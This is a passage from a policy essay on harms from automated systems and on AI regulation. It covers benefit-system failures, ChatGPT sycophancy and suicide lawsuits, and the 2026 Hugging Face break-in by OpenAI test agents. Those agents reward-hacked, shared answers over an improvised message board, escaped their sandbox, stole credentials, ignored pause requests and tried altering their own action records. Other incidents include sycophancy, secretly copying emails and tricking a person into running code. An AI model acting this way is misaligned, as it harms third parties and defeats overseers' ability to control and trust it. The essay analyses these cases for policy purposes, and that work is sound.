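The agency refunded $20.8 million after the 2017 review. In 2024, after two rulings by the Michigan Supreme Court, the state settled a class action by about 3,000 claimants for $20 million, or around $6,700 each before any legal fees. It also awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, as Bridge Michigan reported. That is nearly twice the refunds and settlement combined. Michigan has since begun using AI in processing food aid applications, and Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) cites MiDAS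 as a reason for concern.

MiDAS easily fits both definitions. The agency could have avoided the fault by having an officer read each file before taking anyone's wages, and tens of thousands of people faced false accusations and heavy debts. But like Robodebt, MiDAS seems to have caused harm mainly through fixed rules, so only the Dutch risk model clearly counts as AI among the three benefit systems.

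### ChatGPT and users in distress

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The company wanted the chatbot to be more helpful, but the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed false beliefs and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Users posted examples online within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

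OpenAI explained the fault in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In training, a model receives a reward, a score that the training process tries to increase. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often like to hear that they are right, so the new reward favoured agreement and weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update did well in the company's tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

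It is unclear whether the update caused mass harm. Several hundred million people used ChatGPT every week, but the update was in place for only a few days, and nobody has counted the people it seriously harmed.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had around 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and difficult to measure. The estimates also do not show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, because many of these people would have been in distress without a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful.

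In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, helped him plan his death and offered to draft a suicide note, and that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed the same month, four of them over suicides.

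Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the release of the April update that people often connect with these cases. His parents' case is therefore about how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o from the start.

The chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, but they cannot by themselves settle the disputed point, which is whether the person would have lived if it had written something else. An earlier group of cases did not resolve that question either. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. A settlement does not determine whether the product caused a death.

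Individual deaths are also weak evidence of ChatGPT's overall effect. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users had the same risk as everyone else, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered that risk by 1%, the number of deaths would change by about 700 a year, which nobody could detect by counting lawsuits.

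A company could learn more by comparing two versions of a model on randomly chosen users, although deaths are too rare to be a useful measure. In a group of a million users, only about one or two would be expected to die by suicide in a week. But if 0.15% of them have conversations with signs of suicidal intent, that is 1,500 people, and an increase to 1,800 in the group with the new version would be far too large to be due to chance. Such an increase would be a good reason to delay the release until someone had read the conversations, though it would not prove that the new version causes deaths.

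The April update's design was clearly poor, but the evidence for mass harm from GPT-4o is weaker than the evidence in the three benefit cases. In those cases, officials could compare each decision with the law and the person's records. There is no similar record of what a distressed user would have done without the chatbot.

### Public operators

In each of the three best-documented cases, a public authority chose the badly designed system, ran it and answered to elected politicians. Public control did not prevent harm in these cases. OpenAI, a private company, withdrew its faulty update within days.

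The comparison is somewhat unfair to governments, so these cases do not show that public bodies run automated systems worse than companies do. OpenAI could easily restore the previous version, and its customers could leave if it didn't. Benefit recipients could not switch to another provider, and withdrawing Robodebt meant giving up savings the government had already budgeted for. Government failures are also easier to discover. A royal commission can force a department to hand over its legal advice, whereas a lender or an insurer with a similar fault might settle a few complaints privately and never face an inquiry.

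These cases show that a public body can have the same conflict of interest as a company. The Australian government decided how to calculate the debts, collected the money and defended the method to the Ombudsman. Michigan's agency gained from penalties that its system imposed. Both had an incentive to trust their programs, and the people who had reason to doubt the programs could not switch them off.

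The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) tried to separate these roles. Among its 57 recommendations, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and technical workings. It also recommended that departments publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and show Cabinet any legal advice on whether a proposal needed a change in the law. Sharing the legal advice would have required no technical knowledge, and ministers would have seen the warning about averaging before they approved the scheme.

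## Whether a design fault in advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules and could harm only the people whose records they processed. An advanced AI system can work out its own steps towards a goal and carry them out on other people's computers, so a fault in its design could do damage in places its developer never considered. California's SB 53 sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe than many researchers do, who reserve the word for human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

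### Four premises

The argument that a design fault could cause a catastrophe rests on four premises:

1. Designers cannot yet state exactly what they want from an advanced AI system, or verify that it will do what they want.
2. A capable system can pursue a wrong objective effectively.
3. People give such systems access to things that matter, such as computer networks, money and machinery.
4. By the time anyone notices the fault, it may be too late to correct it.

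The mathematician Norbert Wiener set out the core of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that if people start a machine they cannot interrupt, because it acts too fast or its actions cannot be undone, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. For example, a machine that plans a war as if it were a game could ruin the country while winning by the rules it was given, if those rules leave out the country's interests.

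The computer scientist Stuart Russell has given the argument its modern form. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines people asking an extremely capable machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that restores the water quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nobody had thought to tell the machine to leave the atmosphere unchanged.

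This story ends badly only if all four premises hold. If someone had mentioned the oxygen, the machine would have looked for another catalyst. A less capable machine would have found no catalyst. If the machine had only been able to write proposals, a chemist might have noticed the problem before anyone put the catalyst in the sea. And if the reaction had taken fifty years, people could have measured the falling oxygen and stopped the reaction.

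### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a command line to carry out a task in many steps, without a person approving each one. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. An independent investigation came out the same day, written by two staff members of METR, which tests frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control.

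In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string of characters, or "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. The company ran tens of thousands of agents without the safeguards it applies to its public products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

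On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task improvised a message board inside OpenAI's network. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. Within hours, the agents could produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read about the test online and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

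About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face's investigators inferred a simpler motive, to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check the agents were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access in several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to security tests. Hugging Face's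 *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but the company had to rebuild servers and replace its keys. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a similar board in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After agents overloaded a server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data,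 and did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July.

The figures for the damage come from the two companies, because the outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in and the quality of the safeguards. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. They found several errors in its analysis and expected there were more. The investigators had better evidence on the number of agents and the agents' motives, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

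### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that the company had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises these cases and a fourth that Anthropic disclosed by September. The model Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before it stopped. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and then read a user's personal information.

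The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately looked for such behaviour and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a model tried to trick a person into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

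None of these incidents caused mass harm. The known damage is stolen data, deleted records and the cost of repairs. Most of the agents were taking security tests, some with safeguards switched off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often released products misbehave. They do show that a faulty test can harm companies not involved in it.

Nobody has a reliable count of loss-of-control incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, listed 59 between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The two organisations must be counting very different things, and an increase in either figure could come from better reporting.

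### Stating and checking the objective

The Hugging Face incident supports the premise that designers can't yet state what they want precisely enough. OpenAI wanted agents that solve tasks by permitted means, but training rewards an agent when its result passes a check. An agent that gets around the check can earn the same reward, which makes it more likely to do so again. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced complex cheating, which became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The company had also trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both traits are useful in an assistant, but together they helped produce a group of agents that would not give up on an impossible task.

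Checking what a system has learned is just as difficult. OpenAI identified the trend in cheating only when it reviewed the records after the attack. On 18 November, it disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, a safety measure had a side effect that its designers did not foresee and still can't fully explain.

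Stories about machines that take every instruction literally, such as Russell's ocean machine, apply less well to today's language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and would probably mention the oxygen without being told. But a model can recognise what people want and still do something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often understood that they were breaking the rules. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal as a reason to go on. Others refused to take part and called the attack unethical. Clearer instructions will not fix this problem, because the ExploitGym instructions already told each agent to use only the intended weakness.

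### How capable the systems are

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models can become capable enough to be dangerous in the way Russell describes. He argues that they lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan properly, so they will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has also offered a mathematical argument. A language model produces its output in small pieces called tokens. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irreparably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

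(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 0.005% chance.

The formula assumes that errors are irreparable, but an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again can recover from many of its mistakes. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were millions of tokens long. The formula predicts practically no chance of success at that length, yet the agents found several previously unknown security flaws and combined them.

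The agents were also much less effective than the scale of the attack suggests. They misunderstood how the scorer worked, spent days on a problem that did not exist, blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Software is also an unusually favourable setting, because an agent finds out within seconds whether a command has worked, whereas a machine trying to change the chemistry of the oceans would have to wait for experiments.

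LeCun may be right about human-level intelligence, which would weaken the argument that AI could cause extinction much more than the argument that it could cause smaller catastrophes. A system that is good only at breaking into computers could still do serious harm if it reached a hospital network or a power grid.

### Access to things that matter

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt the buildings and reorganised the work around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals and power companies want evidence before they trust a new system. That delay gives people time to find faults while the stakes are low.

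Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They argue that if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They also expect ordinary safety engineering to work on AI. Engineers already know how to give a system only the access it needs, monitor what it does and include a way to stop it.

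Some of the evidence from the Hugging Face incident supports them. In later tests, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI produced these figures itself, when it already knew what to look for, but they suggest that known methods could have prevented the attack. Outside the AI industry, several American banks are already restricting what their agents can access, according to Hindustan Times, and India's central bank has proposed that financial firms be able to switch off their models.

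The incident also reveals a gap in the argument from slow adoption. Hugging Face never chose to adopt OpenAI's test agents. OpenAI had given the agents access to a server for installing software, and they obtained the rest of their access themselves. Cautious customers delay the use of AI in their own organisations, but they can't delay its use in a developer's laboratory, where the newest and least tested models run first. Kapoor himself expects AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of an article in WIRED.

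Other people worry about the access that organisations deliberately give AI systems. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, told WIRED that using such models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. An unreliable model could cause such a failure without escaping or outwitting anyone.

### Correcting the fault in time

In the formula for the number of people harmed by the ambulance software, the daily harm is constant. An agent that uses each computer it enters to reach others can do more harm each day than the day before. Suppose the number of computers affected starts at one and doubles daily, reaching 8 after three days and 4,096 after twelve. Finding the fault in three days instead of twelve would then divide the harm by 512, compared with four if the harm accumulated steadily.

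Schneier, a security expert, compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm, a program that a student released on the early internet in 1988. The student misjudged how often it would copy itself, and it overloaded thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of all those connected. He released the program on purpose, but the damage was unintended and came from this design fault.

Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July, which Wijk and colleagues identify as one reason why activity in the attack on Hugging Face fell. Hugging Face's defenders also removed the intruders. OpenAI, which had started the runs, did not yet know that anything was wrong.

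The best evidence against the fourth premise is that OpenAI could still stop its agents once it understood what had happened. It halted the tests soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. But finding a fault can take far longer than shutting down the agent. In Manifold Security's list, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, though some companies probably knew of the problem well before they disclosed it.

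Russell gives a reason to expect later systems to be harder to stop: a system can't reach its goal if it is switched off, so a capable system with almost any goal has some reason to avoid that. The behavior of the agents in July is only weak evidence of this. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had created as small tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and the investigators only rarely saw signs that they wanted to deceive people. But developers rely on the same records when they need to find a fault quickly.

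Having several safeguards protects a developer much less if one decision can remove most of them. In July, one decision about how to conduct the test removed several of OpenAI's safeguards at once. This weakens the argument, made by some people who accept the points above, that a competent developer's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe unless there was also misuse or gross negligence. Suppose a developer has four safeguards, and each misses one dangerous run in ten. If they fail independently, only one dangerous run in 10,000 gets past all four. If a single decision switches off three of them, one in ten gets through.

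It is debatable whether OpenAI's mistakes amounted to gross negligence. The staff on call in June made a judgement that many people might have made, since the agents had not yet attacked another company. If ordinary lapses like that one can combine to cause a catastrophe, the objection is wrong. If only gross negligence can cause one, the objection is right about the cause, but it gives no reason to leave the decisions to developers, because a grossly negligent developer is the kind that most needs an outside check.

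### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. It also said that the systems were improving in relevant abilities, such as working without supervision, and that experts disagreed widely about the risk. The July incident is consistent with this conclusion, because the report defines loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain control, and OpenAI regained control of its agents. Russell uses the term more broadly. In November, he called the incident a "significant" loss of control and warned that something similar could happen in financial markets.

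*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers so far, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. One group was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group was asked how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The answers evidently depend on the wording of the question, so even a large survey can't provide a precise probability.

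Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, give lower estimates than AI experts. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The two groups' estimates hardly converged after months of exchanging arguments.

The surveys from autumn 2026 are small. In October, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe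 the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors answered 60–80%. Others considered the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

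Some of the people who know advanced AI best are among the most worried about it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so these researchers' views may not be typical.

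Part of the disagreement comes from multiplying several uncertain numbers. Suppose two experts each estimate the chance that a future system has a seriously wrong objective, that it is capable enough to pursue that objective, that it gets access to something vital, and that nobody corrects it in time. Each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. One expert answers 90%, 80%, 80% and 40%, which gives a 23% chance of catastrophe. The other answers 60%, 40%, 30% and 10%, which gives 0.7%. The first result is 32 times the second, although the experts' answers to each question differ by at most a factor of four.

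Even a low estimate, such as a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people, corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths, far more than most governments would tolerate from any other technology. Khlaaf objects that people often discuss extinction without quantified evidence while neglecting technical dangers that engineers could assess rigorously. Her criticism also applies to the 30 million figure, which is no more reliable than the largely intuitive estimate behind it. Governments could learn more from things they can measure, such as how long a developer takes to notice that its agents have left a test.

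## The objection that legislators do not understand the technology

The competence objection is that legislators lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI well. Suppose a legislature wants developers to report how long they take to notice that an agent has left its test environment. Legislators would have to define an agent, decide what counts as leaving, and choose which companies must report. If the objection is right, they would probably get some of this wrong. Some people who raise the objection want no government rules at all, while others only want legislators to leave the details to someone else.

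### Three versions of the objection

The most sweeping version of this objection is that nobody in government can get the rules right. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, took this view in a television interview in May 2023. According to Hetzner's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, he argued that nobody outside the industry knows enough to say what limits on AI are reasonable. He preferred that the leading companies agree among themselves to avoid a race to the bottom.

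Schmidt's remedy works only if the companies know enough themselves. They know more than legislators about how to train a model, but OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Legislators can also get advice from people like Schmidt, who had chaired a commission on AI that Congress set up.

One can share Schmidt's doubts about government and still reject his remedy. The legal scholar Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that neither legislatures nor agencies can gather the scattered, changing information that detailed rules for AI would need. He also expects capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. He would instead rely on courts to apply old, general law on fraud, contracts and negligence. But his point about information also counts against companies and courts. The company that sold the ambulance software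 did not know the roads in three hundred cities, and a judge sees one case at a time.

A narrower version of the objection is that legislatures cannot write good rules for AI but a more specialised body might. Scherer argued in 2016 that legislatures have the democratic mandate to set policy on AI but little technical expertise, and proposed creating an agency. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators.

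The mildest version of the objection is that legislatures can set aims but not details. The narrower version tends to become this one, because a legislature still has to create the specialised body and tell it what to achieve. But choosing an aim can also require technical knowledge. A legislature that ordered every city to minimise the average wait for an ambulance would have made the software's fault a legal requirement.

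### How much knowledge a rule needs

All three versions rely on much the same argument. Good rules for AI require technical knowledge, which legislators and their staff do not have. They can get it, but mainly from the companies they are supposed to regulate. And by the time they have learned enough to pass a law, the technology has changed.

Some rules take far more technical knowledge to write than others. Requiring an officer to read each file first would have prevented most of the harm from MiDAS, and nobody needs to understand software to write that rule. A rule requiring developers to prove that their models have no hidden objectives would be far harder to write, since even the developers don't know how to prove it.

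Idaho's legislature dealt with both kinds of rule in a single bill in 2019. Courts use risk assessment software to help decide which defendants can go home before their trial, and the bill originally would have required proof that the software was free of bias. According to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), opponents disputed that racial bias existed, and it was unclear how anyone would check the software. The sponsor narrowed the bill, and both chambers passed a version that opened the software's documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

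The legislators avoided a rule they could not have enforced, but they also gave up the part that would have helped defendants most directly. A defendant in Idaho can find out how the software calculates a score, but the score may still be unfair. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern in Illinois, where both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants if AI would analyze their video interviews and get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making employers report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. Weak rules may therefore reflect political compromise as much as a lack of knowledge.

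### What legislators know

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Just over half of all respondents (the paper gives both 52% and 54%) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they would. Between the two surveys, the share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%.

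These officials apparently want to regulate a technology many of them do not understand. That can be reasonable, just as it is reasonable to want lifts inspected without knowing how they work. Most of the officials (57%) also thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to study it. Hatz and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to state and federal legislators.

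In 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 108 British members of parliament about AI for Appraise, an AI policy network. Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (UK Tech News, 2023) reports that even fewer, 6%, thought existing regulators had the necessary skills, though regulators are the obvious alternative to legislators.

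In a more recent poll, from March 2026, 40 of Ohio's 132 legislators answered questions about AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most respondents used AI in their own work and that 38% were undecided about whether the government should use it more. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI. Republicans were split, with 40% preferring the states, 28% the federal government, 8% no regulation and the rest undecided. Someone who builds AI models could also be undecided on these questions, so indecision doesn't necessarily mean that a legislator misunderstands the technology.

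None of these surveys tested what the respondents knew. People who say they feel uninformed may be comparing themselves with an engineer, and a legislator who has spent a month on the subject may feel less sure than one who has read a single article. Legislators would probably give similar answers about drug trials or jet engines, which governments already regulate. The respondents may also be unrepresentative. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 7,355 state legislators, and the 129 who replied (about 2%) were probably more interested in AI than the rest. Self-reports still show that many legislators would welcome advice.

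### What gets their attention

Field experiments avoid the problems of self-reports by recording what people do. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office to receive expert information, a story, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. They then recorded who clicked on a link and who registered for or attended a webinar.

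Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher among offices that got expert information and 34% higher among those that got a story, so the two worked about equally well. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom the police arrested by mistake because of facial recognition software. A legislator can learn from this real case what kind of harm a law should prevent, so engaging with the story does not show a preference for anecdotes over facts.

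The experiment measured clicks, which show interest but not understanding. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that offices in states without any AI laws were more likely to engage, so the legislators with the least experience were not avoiding the subject. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged much more than those that meet for a month a year. This suggests that the problem is partly a shortage of time and staff, which could be addressed with more funding.

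### How policymakers define AI

Another way to judge policymakers' understanding is to look at how they define AI. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared definitions in policy documents with the views of AI researchers. In one of its surveys, 65% of 86 researchers preferred a definition based on what a system does, such as pursuing a specified goal. In the policy documents, 57% of definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. A British House of Commons committee, for example, wrote of software that would "simulate elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification".

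The difference matters when officials decide which systems a law covers. In another survey, 80% of the researchers agreed that automatic licence plate readers use AI, but earlier research found that city employees did not count them as AI. If a law covers only machines that think like people, the police can keep using plate readers without having to comply with it.

The study is weaker evidence against legislators than it may appear. Its 40 documents came from governments, campaign groups and companies, including Microsoft, and 15 of them made recommendations about AI without defining it. People with plenty of technical knowledge evidently write vague definitions too. The EU's legislators could also copy a good definition instead of inventing one. Krafft and colleagues recommended the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU's AI Act now uses one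 very close to it.

### Borrowing knowledge

Congress has many sources of advice on technology. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists personal and committee staff, support agencies, universities, think tanks and lobbyists, among others. Advice that is both expert and independent is harder to find. In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, 81% said access to good nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress* (2017), which presented the survey, concluded that members lacked the time and resources to understand and consider legislation properly. This problem predates ChatGPT and affects much more than AI legislation.

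AI companies readily offer information to legislators, and in offices without technical staff, their briefings easily become the main source. *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that in one year Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million. Much of Meta's and Google's spending was on matters other than AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI.

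Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it technical advice, and the office produced some 750 reports before it closed in 1995. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. When the office closed, it had about 140 permanent staff and cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. At its average of 33 reports a year, that was roughly $670,000 a report in 1995 dollars.

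The $48.5 million that the four companies spent on lobbying would therefore pay for the office at its old size. Zach Graves, Hammond's colleague, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, which is still very little in a national budget. Even a well-funded office could finish a thorough study after the vote, and it would depend on the goodwill of the legislators it reports to. Newt Gingrich's Republicans abolished the original office as part of their campaign for smaller government.

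Congressional committees also have 33% fewer staff than in 1994, and the support agencies have 39% fewer, according to the R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*. First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* adds that the changes of the 1990s moved expertise and power from committees and ordinary members to the leaders of the House. A party leader with expert staff may still produce a good AI bill, but the members who vote on it are less able to find its mistakes.

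The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the old office's work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 staff, which has since grown to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but does not fully replace the old office. Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release. A small office can evidently work quickly, but legislators may not use its studies.

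Fellowships are cheaper for Congress because someone else usually pays. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in Congress and federal agencies. Critics object that such programmes often have links to the technology industry. Donors can also have their own views on AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has funded Horizon and is known for its concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Even if a fellow's advice is excellent, a legislature that relies on fellows lets donors choose which experts it hears from. Kosar asked why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself.

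Part of the answer to this objection is that some legislators do not want the government to build expertise in AI. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, support for doing so was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. A legislature that chooses not to hire experts will continue to lack expertise, but that is a poor reason to think it could never regulate AI well.

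A legislature can also manage if only a few members understand the subject. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes a study of legislators who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who usually sponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, co-wrote a draft law on frontier models of nearly 270 pages. If the trusted colleague is wrong, however, those who follow may make the same mistake.

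Legislators can also learn from outside witnesses, not all of whom work for AI companies. In Idaho, the head of a trade association for bail insurers was central to drafting the bill on risk assessment software. The software threatened his members' business, because defendants released without bail have no bail to insure. His strong financial interest was opposed to that of the software's makers, and he gave legislators a good reason to ask what the makers were hiding.

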